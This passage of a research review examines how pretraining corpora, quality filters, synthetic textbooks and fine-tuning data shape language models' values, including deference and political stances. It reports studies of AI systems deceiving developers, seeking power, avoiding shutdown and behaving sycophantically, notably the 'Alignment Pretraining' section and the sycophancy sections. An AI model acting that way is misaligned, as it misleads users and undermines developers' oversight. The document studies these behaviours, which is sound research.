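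Microsoft released the trained phi-1.5 model but not the synthetic textbooks used to train it. Outsiders can test whether the model defers to supposed experts, but if it does, they cannot find out whether the behavior came from the textbooks.

### How alike the texts are

Chen and colleagues also directly measured how much a generator repeats itself. They wanted a measure of variety based on meaning, because older methods mostly count repeated words or check how well a file compresses. A language model first reads small random samples of a corpus and proposes features on which the texts differ. It then sorts ten texts at a time into groups by those features, giving its reasons, and a second prompt checks the groups. The researchers repeat this 5,000 times.

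The score for a corpus is

D = (1/N) Σ Cᵢ/Sᵢ

where N is the number of rounds, Cᵢ is the number of groups in round i, and Sᵢ is the number of texts per group. If ten texts fall into five pairs, the round scores 5/2, or 2.5. If they fall into two groups of five, it scores 2/5, or 0.4. A higher score means a more varied corpus.

The team then generated corpora in different ways, mixed them with 34 billion tokens of real text, and trained models of 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the result. Using 300,000 topics generally gave more variety than 100,000. Asking for more texts on each topic helped at first, but the gain later stopped or reversed. Varying the style and writing for a range of invented readers helped considerably. GPT-4o wrote more varied text than GPT-3.5, and combining the output of several generators added a little more variety.

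Hugging Face wrote prompts for Cosmopedia's second version that better suited its purpose, but the resulting dataset was less varied than the first, and models trained on it did worse on the benchmarks. The loss of variety seems to have been a side effect of the new prompts, and a developer who looked only at the quality of individual texts could easily have missed it.

The variety score is weak evidence about values, however. A corpus could cover 300,000 topics in a dozen styles and still have the questioner apologise in nearly every text. The method would detect this only if the sorting model happened to choose apology as a feature and some of the texts lacked it. A corpus in which every chapter opens with a definition would look repetitive without favouring any conduct, so low variety is only a reason to look for a repeated norm.

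Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers (2025) came closer to measuring a value in the text itself. They found that AI-written stories favour stability over change, which is a preference about how life should go as well as a habit of plotting. The finding doesn't show whether a second model trained on such stories would advise a user who is thinking of leaving a job to stay.

Others have since extended the Cosmopedia approach to new languages. OpenCSG's *chinese-cosmopedia* (2026) contains about 15 million entries and 60 billion tokens of Chinese text, which OpenCSG describes as cleaned and deduplicated. The entries may still share a plot, a tone or a view of authority, because deduplication does not detect these similarities.

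### Newer corpora and their benchmarks

Research on synthetic pretraining data grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, and most of it concerns efficiency. *Demystifying Synthetic Data* compares web text, rephrased web text, generated textbooks and mixtures of these, using more than 1,000 trained models. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, by Qin, Dong and colleagues, examines whether adding synthetic data improves a model as predictably as adding web text does. *BeyondWeb*, which introduced a method for generating synthetic data in 2025, reports that the method beat Cosmopedia on benchmarks.

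*Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that synthetic textbooks work better in mid-training if the generator organises them as whole books, and that the gain appeared in two model settings. The method retrieves material from a searchable index of an existing corpus. Norms could enter at this step too, since the search determines which sources a book draws on. The researchers trained each version of the model only once, so they could not tell how much of a difference came from chance variation between training runs.

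These comparisons rank corpora by what the resulting models can do. They are useful for that, but they don't test whether the top-ranked corpus teaches deference. A corpus might even rank first partly because its texts are so uniform in manner, if that uniformity suits the tests.

### Text about AI and the conduct of AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured how models behave as well as their skill. They asked whether a model becomes less trustworthy if its pretraining data describes AI systems behaving badly, a possibility raised by Falcon-7B's murderous answer. They call a model "misaligned" if it acts against what its developers or users intend, for example by deceiving them, seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

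They began by having Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. Each question puts an AI in a difficult situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the team generated millions of documents about AIs in similar situations. Half showed the AI doing the right thing and half the wrong thing. The documents included news stories, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. The team generated no documents for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, so that it could use them to test whether what a model learned from the documents carried over to new situations.

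The team then compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web data, and another on the same data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, which showed misaligned AIs for one model and aligned AIs for the other. The figures below are the share of questions on which each base model chose the misaligned action.

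| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Web data with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web data plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web data plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AIs had a very large effect, which carried over to questions they were not written for. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Random guessing between the two options would pick the misaligned one half the time, so 51 per cent is close to chance. On the questions without matching documents, the bad examples made no difference.

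The second row of the table is the most relevant to unintended values. Removing web text about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, and most of the people who wrote that text were not trying to teach language models how to behave. The drop to 9 per cent shows the effect of an intended value, much as the Chinese textbook reform did, because Tice and colleagues wrote the aligned documents to improve the model's conduct.

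The filtered model may have been worse at interpreting the questions because its training data contained little about AI in such situations. Ignorance alone should have pushed its answers towards 50 per cent, but they moved away from it. The model may have chosen whichever action sounded nicer. The filter also removed text about unfriendly fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and the team replaced the missing text with repeats of other documents, so the two models' training data differed in more than its coverage of real AI.

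The team then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, which reduced these differences but did not remove them. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary data. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the bad behaviour may have made it easier for later training to correct.

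Timing also mattered. Adding aligned documents only in the last 1 per cent of the base model's training gave a final rate of 15.2 per cent, close to the 13.2 per cent from including them throughout, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. Developers of models such as Olmo 3 also put much of their synthetic data near the end. If the same holds for other kinds of text, a norm in this late data could have more influence than its share of the total suggests.

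Ordinary benchmarks would hardly have revealed any of this. Across seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, scored from 0 to 1, the finished models averaged 0.49 when trained on ordinary data and 0.45 when trained with aligned documents throughout. A developer comparing those averages would have seen that the second model was slightly weaker, but not that it was much less likely to choose deception.

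The experiment has clear limits. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The models were far less capable than the leading ones, and they were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

The documents were also about AI systems, and the test questions addressed the model as an AI, so the connection was obvious. A story about Maya has no such link to the model. A model could learn from it how patients behave, and become more deferential. But a chatbot answers questions, so its role is closer to Dr Harris's than to Maya's, and it might instead learn to expect apologies from people who argue. Comparing models trained on Maya stories with and without the apologies could show which happens. Adding half a billion tokens of either version at the end of a base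 model's training would be affordable.

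## Filters that keep only educational web pages

A developer can also change what a model learns from a corpus without generating any text, by choosing which existing pages to keep. Even if the remaining pages are all accurate, whatever the developer discards becomes part of the null curriculum.

In 2024, Hugging Face released FineWeb, which holds 15 trillion tokens of English web text from Common Crawl, and FineWeb-Edu, the part of it that a classifier rated as educational. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes both.

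### How the FineWeb-Edu filter works

Running a large language model on all of FineWeb would have been very expensive, so the team used one on a sample of pages and trained a much smaller program to imitate it.

1. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. The team trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these scores and tested it on the rest. The classifier converts a page into a list of numbers that represents its content, then uses them to predict Llama's score.
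3. The team ran the classifier on the whole of FineWeb, rounded its scores to whole numbers and dropped every page that scored below 3.

Llama was instructed to build up each score one point at a time. Filtering left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 per cent of the text.

| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on educational topics, even among advertisements |
| Second | Some material relevant to education, though it may be superficial, disorganised or incoherent |
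| Third | Key concepts from school curricula, coherently presented, perhaps like the introduction to a textbook |
| Fourth | Highly relevant material for grade school or below in a clear, consistent style, perhaps like a textbook chapter with exercises |
| Fifth | Outstanding teaching material with detailed reasoning, easy to follow and free of anything non-educational or complex |

The list includes writing style and resemblance to a textbook, but not accuracy. The preference for textbook-like prose is therefore an intended value. So is the preference for simple material, which the team requested to stop Llama from favouring very technical pages such as research abstracts. The team chose the threshold of 3 for its benchmark results. None of these stated purposes concerns how a text should treat doctors, patients or people who ask awkward questions, so any effect on that treatment would be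 unintended.

The filter also changed the mix of subjects. Penedo and colleagues found more about education, history and politics in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, and less about business, law, entertainment and travel. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that science made up 19 per cent of a large sample of FineWeb-Edu and health nearly 18 per cent. The health share matters because health pages are likely to supply many of a model's examples of doctors and patients.

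Other developers have adopted this method. *Fanar* (2025), which describes an Arabic-centred AI system, reports using the same scoring prompt on Arabic web pages and keeping about 20 per cent of them. A definition of educational value that Hugging Face wrote for English pages thus influenced which pages an Arabic model was trained on.

### The DataComp-LM classifier

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) defined quality by example instead of by a list of criteria. They trained a simple classifier, which looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words, on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text from OpenHermes and the Reddit forum for simple explanations, sources the Olmo team also used later. The other half were a random sample of web text. The researchers then kept the top-scoring 10 per cent of pages.

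They also tried more traditional examples of good text. On a set of 22 tests, scored so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100, a model trained on their chosen selection scored 41.0. The score was 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia and 37.5 when they came from a mixture of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, describe the winning examples as mostly conversations with GPT-4. The pages most like GPT-4's answers survive filtering, so a chatbot's manner can enter a corpus that people wrote. Wettig and colleagues also found that FineWeb-Edu's filter has more effect on the mix of topics, and DataComp-LM's has more effect on the mix of formats, such as tutorials and question-and-answer pages.

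### A worked example

Suppose clinic staff wrote 5,000 web pages about looking after a child with a cold, and parents wrote another 5,000. The two sets are equally accurate and useful. On content alone, 50 per cent of the pages in each set would score 0 or 1, 30 per cent would score 2, 15 per cent would score 3, 4 per cent would score 4 and 1 per cent would score 5. But the parents write about their own week, with jokes and digressions, and each of their pages loses a point for this.

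| Lowest score kept | Clinic pages left | Parents' pages left | Parents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 29% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 250 | 20% |
| 4 | 250 | 50 | 17% |

The general rule is

odds after = odds before × (parents' keep rate / clinics' keep rate)

where the odds are the number of parents' pages for each clinic page. At a threshold of 3, the filter keeps 5 per cent of the parents' pages and 20 per cent of the clinics', so the odds fall from 1 to 1/4.

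Suppose that one parent in ten describes going back to the doctor because the first diagnosis was wrong, and that no clinic page does. Before filtering, 500 of the 10,000 pages contain such a story, or 5 per cent. If those pages score like the other parents' pages, 25 of the remaining 1,250 contain one, or 2 per cent. The training data then has a smaller share of stories about patients who were right to persist, even though the filter added no false statements and did not score pages on what they imply about doctors.

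A full point is a large penalty, however. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages to read like Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose by 0.3, from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 per cent of the pages crossed the threshold of 3. If three in ten of the parents' pages lost a point, an average loss of 0.3, the parents' share would fall only to 44 per cent.

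Even the smaller figure may overstate the effect of style, since a rewrite can also make a muddled page clearer. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced part of the problem to Llama. When students applied the same criteria to 100 pages, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most when rewritten, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

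### Whose writing the early filters kept

For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI filtered web text with a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher.

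Each of these effects was modest. Doubling the median home value in a school's area was associated with an average score one percentage point higher, and all the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Topic could matter much more. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than articles about food. Text in the first or second person scored about 5 points lower. The filter did not give higher scores to reliable news outlets than to unreliable ones.

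*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters for quality or English on 10.3 million websites whose owners described themselves on an "about" page. The quality classifiers tended to keep the pages of news correspondents and composers and to drop those of home inspectors and estate agents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. The English filters gave low scores to pages from Asia, even after the researchers accounted for topic.

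Nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals', even when the topic was the same. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations have professional editors. In the worked example, some of these filters might therefore have removed the clinics' pages more often than the parents'. A filter's description is a poor guide to whose writing it removes, and finding out requires running it on real pages.

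### Audits of newer filters

Both of those studies predate FineWeb-Edu. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 corpora, including FineWeb-Edu, for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Their detector found it in 0.03 per cent of the documents in a sample of FineWeb and 0.0009 per cent of those in FineWeb-Edu, about one-thirtieth of the rate. The detector makes many mistakes. When speakers of the variety checked texts it had selected from another corpus, they found features of African American Language in fewer than half, so the comparison between the two corpora is more informative than either percentage.

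Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Keeping more of the text that the detector found would not necessarily help, because in C4, an older web corpus, that text included rap lyrics and posts in which companies imitated Black speech to sell things. A model could learn a caricature of African American Language from these. If a corpus contains almost no explanations in African American Language, a model might also come to associate knowledge with standard English, so the omission could affect how the model frames knowledge as well as what it knows.

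In a short bias check, Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu associates "man" with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy". They considered these associations more expected in educational writing about history and health. That may well be true, but textbook conventions can also reflect a view of men and women, as the study of Texas history books found.

### The case for filtering

Filtering clearly improves benchmark scores. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and the other from FineWeb-Edu. The educational text raised the score from 33 to 37 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and from 46 to 57 per cent on ARC, which contains school science questions. Li, Fang and colleagues trained a model on their own filtered corpus that scored 64 per cent on MMLU, close to Meta's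 Llama 3 8B, with less than a sixth of the computation.

These tests resemble school exams, so they suit a filter that looks for school material. But *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes the gains to removing bad text, and reports cases in which filtered web text trained a better model than the supposedly high-quality examples themselves. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on imitating one preferred style.

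Wettig and colleagues achieved a similar gain by setting the proportions of topics and formats directly. Across nine tests, their model averaged 54.6 per cent, compared with 54.2 for FineWeb-Edu and 51.6 for the unfiltered corpus. Reproducing only the mix of topics and formats that the FineWeb-Edu filter selects preserved up to 84 per cent of the filter's benefit. A developer who sets proportions this way still chooses what a model is trained on, but other people can see those choices and argue with them.

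Defenders also say that filters remove abusive text. Penedo and colleagues' results give this some support. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting posts from misogynist forums than the model trained on FineWeb, which suggests it had seen less text like them.

But a quality filter does not necessarily reduce the share of harmful text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) built a quality classifier like GPT-3's and applied it to sentences that mention a named person. It kept 55 per cent of all sentences and 69.3 per cent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so the flagged sentences made up a larger share of the text afterwards.

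Toxicity flags are unreliable. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of the content that toxicity filters had flagged. A word list that developers have used to clean training data flagged mentions of transgender people much more often than mentions of cisgender people. Using a model to judge text can also introduce a standard of politeness. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) describes adjusting some labels by hand because GPT-4o mini sometimes labelled "shut up" as toxic.

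### From a skewed corpus to a skewed model

There is fairly direct evidence that filtering weakens a model's knowledge of some groups. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. Training on FineWeb-Edu, the filtered version, instead of FineWeb raised perplexity from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English, and by less, from 99 to 192, on tweets in the English associated with white Americans.

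There is less evidence about values. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares the political stances in training documents with those of models. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 means the patterns match perfectly. The correlation was already 0.91 between an Olmo 3 base model and its mid-training data.

We would expect this correlation if models absorb the opinions in their pretraining data, but it cannot establish that they do. If most large corpora favour the same policies, a model's stances could match those of a corpus it was never trained on. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of a quality filter. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) retrieves documents on the issues in 32 US Supreme Court cases and scores their political stances. Applying this method to FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu could measure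 part of the filter's effect by showing whether it changed the balance of opinion.

Tice and colleagues provide the best causal evidence that selecting training data can change a model's behaviour. They found that removing most web discussion of AI made a base model less likely to choose misaligned actions. However, their filter targeted a subject closely connected to the test, whereas an educational filter would affect deference only indirectly. Removing examples of a behaviour also does not guarantee that a model will lack it, as developers have found when filtering a teacher model's unwanted behaviour out of fine-tuning data.

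Hugging Face has published the models it trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, so investigators can test for deference without pretraining their own. They could have both models continue a conversation in which a patient questions a doctor, and count how often the patient backs down. They could then fine-tune both models on the same data and test whether either assistant defers more to a user who claims to be a doctor. If the FineWeb-Edu model defers more, they could train a third model on FineWeb pages with the same mix of topics as FineWeb-Edu. Comparing it with the other two would help show whether the difference comes from the subject matter or from the way the selected pages were written.

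## Deference and opinions learned from instruction data

Fine-tuning data is easier to study than a pretraining corpus because the datasets are smaller, developers have published several popular ones, and a researcher can train the same base model on two of them and compare the results. Much of the evidence on how models learn deference from training data therefore comes from fine-tuning. The most studied form of deference is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they seem to want to hear, for instance by endorsing a false claim because the user believes it.

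### Agreeing with a professor

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, the same models after fine-tuning on instructions. The models answered survey questions with no correct answer, about politics, philosophy and language research. When the prompt included an invented user's opinion, the smallest Flan-PaLM repeated that opinion 26 per cent more often than the smallest PaLM. The models showed no particular preference for the user's answer when the opinion was left out.

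The rate also rose with model size, by 19.8 per cent between the PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and by another 10 per cent between those with 62 billion and 540 billion. These were base models, so some of the tendency existed before fine-tuning.

The team then tested the models on 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt gave no opinion, all but the smallest Flan-PaLM rejected the sums almost every time. When the user agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too. In the published example, the user is a professor of mathematics who gives no reason for believing the sum, so a model that agrees is deferring in the strict sense.

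Wei and colleagues suggest that the models learned to follow users' opinions as well as their instructions because nothing in the instruction data distinguished the two. If they are right, the cause was a null curriculum, meaning that the models learned from what the data left out. No example showed an assistant following a request while rejecting the belief that came with it. That omission would have been enough to teach the models to accept a false sum, even if no example showed an assistant accepting one.

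Their remedy fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, then added invented users who agreed or disagreed with them, so that a user's opinion didn't predict whether a claim was true. They dropped claims that the model could not already judge, because training on those would only teach it to guess. After brief fine-tuning on this data, the models repeated users' opinions on the survey questions between 4.7 and 10 per cent less often. The larger models also rejected false sums whatever the user said, although the new data contained no mathematics.

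The smallest model instead began agreeing with every false sum after training on the data, which was written to teach independence. Wei and colleagues think the model was too small to tell true claims from false ones.

These results are dated. The models are several generations old, and even in 2023 the team found little sycophancy of this kind in preliminary tests of ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

### What human raters reward

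Preference data could teach sycophancy more directly. If people like to hear that they are right, they will pick agreeable answers, and a model trained on their choices will become more agreeable. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which paid workers chose the better of two answers. They described the answers by a set of features and estimated how much each feature affected the chance that an answer was chosen when the others were equal.

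Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features that best predicted raters' choices. They also found that people, and the models trained to imitate their judgements, sometimes rated a convincingly written sycophantic answer above a truthful one. But raters also tended to favour truthful answers, and the researchers wrote only that the data "somewhat" rewards agreement. This result is also old, and concerns a dataset from 2022.

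The problem became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study of how training changes a model's values, cites this as a case where tuning on human preferences taught a bad habit even though every dataset was meant to teach good ones.

More recent measurements suggest a smaller role for human raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is often correct, as when a user says that antibiotics don't cure colds. The Meta team therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only where the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. A model judge labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then scored each answer on a seven-step scale from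 strong challenge to explicit validation. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92 per cent of 299 test items.

They applied the judge to three collections of human preferences: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena holds votes from ordinary users who compare two models' answers. Community Alignment holds choices by people in five countries, gathered to study differences in values.

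| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters leaned towards agreeable answers, but not by much, and often where agreement was right. On valid factual claims, they favoured the more agreeable answer by over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differed most where the user was wrong. On invalid claims about morals or other people's conduct, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF raters favoured it by 3.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. These projects recruited different people and gave them different tasks, so "human feedback" is too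 broad an explanation for the preference for agreeable answers.

A model can learn to defer to users even from a dataset in which the users are correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that raters may approve of agreement for good reasons, while the model learns the simpler lesson that agreement is rewarded. A small gap in the data can also have a large effect on the model, because training applies the same slight pressure thousands of times.

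Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran a training experiment with automated graders. From a list of 3,602 values, they selected 20 that seemed likely to make a model judge favour sycophantic answers, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, using a judge whose grading instructions either emphasised or suppressed one of these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with emphasis than with suppression. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

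The effect is modest, and the team searched for values that would produce it. But it shows how a developer could train in a value unintentionally, because a judge told to reward empathy may also reward giving in. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Ibrahim and co-authors had already found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

An assistant's sycophancy depends on the context in its prompt as well as on its training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An investigator comparing two training sets therefore has to give the models trained on them the same context.

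### Opinions from two instruction sets

A model can also acquire opinions that don't depend on who is asking. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked such opinions through fine-tuning. They started from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots, removed the purely factual ones, and kept 50 questions on each of 11 contested topics, including immigration and abortion.

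At intervals during training, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these estimates over all the answers on a topic. For example, if the averages for immigration went from 0.3 support, 0.6 neutral and 0.1 oppose before training to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 afterwards, the model would have drifted by 0.2 towards support. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements and agreed with 92 per cent of them.

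They fine-tuned four base models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families on two popular datasets. The last row of the table gives the drift for one of these models, a Llama with 3 billion parameters.

| | WildChat | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Real conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot | Tasks and answers that an OpenAI model wrote, starting from 175 human examples |
| Training examples | 255,751 | 46,801 |
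| Main stance in examples related to the 11 topics | 72.3% neutral | 67% supportive |
| Drift on immigration | 0.38 towards neutral | 0.15 towards support |

The same base model thus ended up with different views depending on its training dataset, and each time it shifted towards the views in that dataset. SFT trains a model to imitate the answers in the dataset, including their stance. When the model was trained on WildChat, its shift towards neutrality was close to its peak after only 9 per cent of the training steps.

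The purpose of both datasets was to teach models to follow instructions or to study how people use chatbots, not to decide what a model should think about immigration. Few other cases come as close to meeting all four conditions for an unintended value: the stances are in the data, the models acquired them, different data gave different results, and nobody had stated them as a purpose. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from the chatbot that gave the answers, since GPT-3.5 was known for refusing or avoiding a position. Developers who train on WildChat inherit OpenAI's caution from that period, even if they would have chosen differently.

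WildChat's effect may have been larger because it has more than five times as many examples as Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues connect Alpaca's supportive slant with the general agreeableness of synthetic instruction data, so the slant may not reflect an opinion on immigration. A model that speaks well of whatever a question mentions would count as pro-immigration even if it preferred no policy. Asking each question in two opposite wordings would help to distinguish agreeableness from opinion.

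### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models further using three standard preference optimisation methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO. They used HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, a dataset of model answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The WildChat-trained Llama model's stances on abortion barely changed with either dataset, and the researchers conclude that preference optimisation seldom changes the values that SFT has set.

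The team's own figures suggest a weaker conclusion, that opinions were mostly kept rather than unchanged. With SimPO and UltraFeedback, support rose by 0.27 on climate change and by 0.18 on immigration. Both shifts are larger than the 0.15 that the team counts as a real effect of Alpaca.

The explanation they offer is the value gap, meaning the difference in stance between the preferred answer and the rejected one. In ordinary preference data the gap is small. The two answers to a question about immigration usually take much the same position, and the better one wins because it is clearer, longer or more polite. DPO shows most plainly why this matters. For each pair, it adjusts the model to reduce

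−log σ( β [ log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l) ] )

where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage began, β is a setting the developer chooses, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If both answers are neutral on immigration, becoming more neutral would raise the probability of both and gain very little. The model does better by learning whatever separates them, such as length.

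To test this, the team widened the gap by having a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. The supportive answer was always preferred in one version of the dataset and always rejected in the other. They then trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each version and again measured its stance on immigration.

The results depended heavily on the method. When the data favoured support, already a common stance in the model's answers, DPO moved the model by 0.53 towards support. When the data favoured opposition, DPO moved the model towards opposition, but not far enough to make it the main stance. SimPO produced a shift of 0.15 towards support. PPO produced almost no shift in either direction because it penalises moving away from the SFT model. The shifts grew when the researchers relaxed that penalty.

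Preference data can change a model's opinions if the preferred answers consistently take a different side from the rejected ones. This happens most easily when the model already leans toward the preferred side.

### Counting values in preference data

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, had already tried to list the values in such datasets. They drew up seven categories of values from philosophy and ethics journals, then labelled 6,501 HH-RLHF conversations by hand. Five annotators independently labelled the same 200 conversations, and their agreement was high, at 0.85 out of a perfect 1.

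| Category | Share of conversations | An example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | Where to get a flu vaccination |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% | Which branch of the military is largest |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% | Discouraging a user from robbing a dentist |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% | Declining to compare Latinos to animals |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% | Offering help to a user who is anxious around people |
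| Well-being and peace | 5.9% | How to lose ten pounds |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | Telling a user that hurting a dog is illegal |

The main imbalance is between values about finding things out and all other values. Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three whole datasets, where the imbalance was often greater. Information seeking and knowledge together made up about 66 per cent of HH-RLHF, 84 per cent of OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and 93 per cent of a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4. Justice and rights made up 1.8, 0.04 and 0.2 per cent respectively. In a check of 500 results, people judged 84 per cent correct, but the classifier was notably weaker on empathy and well-being.

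Most of these categories describe what a conversation is about. A question about the size of the army is a request for a fact, and filing it under wisdom doesn't show how the assistant treats the person asking. However, the data contains many examples of supplying facts and very few of weighing one person's rights against another's. Obi and colleagues raise the question of whether training on this data makes a model worse at weighing rights, but they did not train models to test it.

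The audit also seems to support a small value gap. Knowledge accounted for 33.84 per cent of the preferred conversations in HH-RLHF and 33.71 per cent of the rejected ones, and justice for 1.76 per cent of both. But some of this similarity is automatic. The two conversations in a pair begin with the same user question, and the classifier processed only the first 128 tokens, so its input may often have ended before the answers diverged. Bhatia and colleagues' comparison of stances is better evidence.

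Reading the conversations closely, Obi and colleagues found several preferred answers that went along with harmful requests, which would not have shown up in the percentages. In one conversation, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred answer cheerfully helped. A rater choosing between two bad answers still has to pick one, and the dataset then records it as the answer to imitate.

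### When the data contains two opinions

In real instruction data, the examples on a subject rarely all lean the same way. If 70 per cent of them lean one way, a model might reproduce that balance, exaggerate it or settle in the middle. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by controlling the exact mix of examples.

They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which the majorities of two groups disagreed: 200 questions for groups divided by political party, 156 by education and 104 by religion. For each comparison, they set some questions aside and rewrote each of the others in 25 ways to make training examples. They then built 11 versions of the training data, in which the share of answers matching the first group's majority ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and trained three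 base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each version.

To score a model, the team counted the questions on which it gave each group's majority answer:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the counts for the two groups. A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both equally. Suppose that 70 per cent of the training answers were Democratic, and that out of 100 questions the model gives the Democratic answer to 72, the Republican answer to 18 and some other answer to 10. Its score is 72/90, or 0.8. The model has amplified the imbalance by 0.1.

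Liu and colleagues found that, on questions the training data had covered in different words, every model leaned further towards the majority view than its data did. The pattern remained when the researchers used the probabilities the model gave to all the options, so it can't be due only to models picking the likelier answer every time, which would turn a 70 per cent majority into 100 per cent. When the model reasoned before answering, its score came close to the actual mixture of views.

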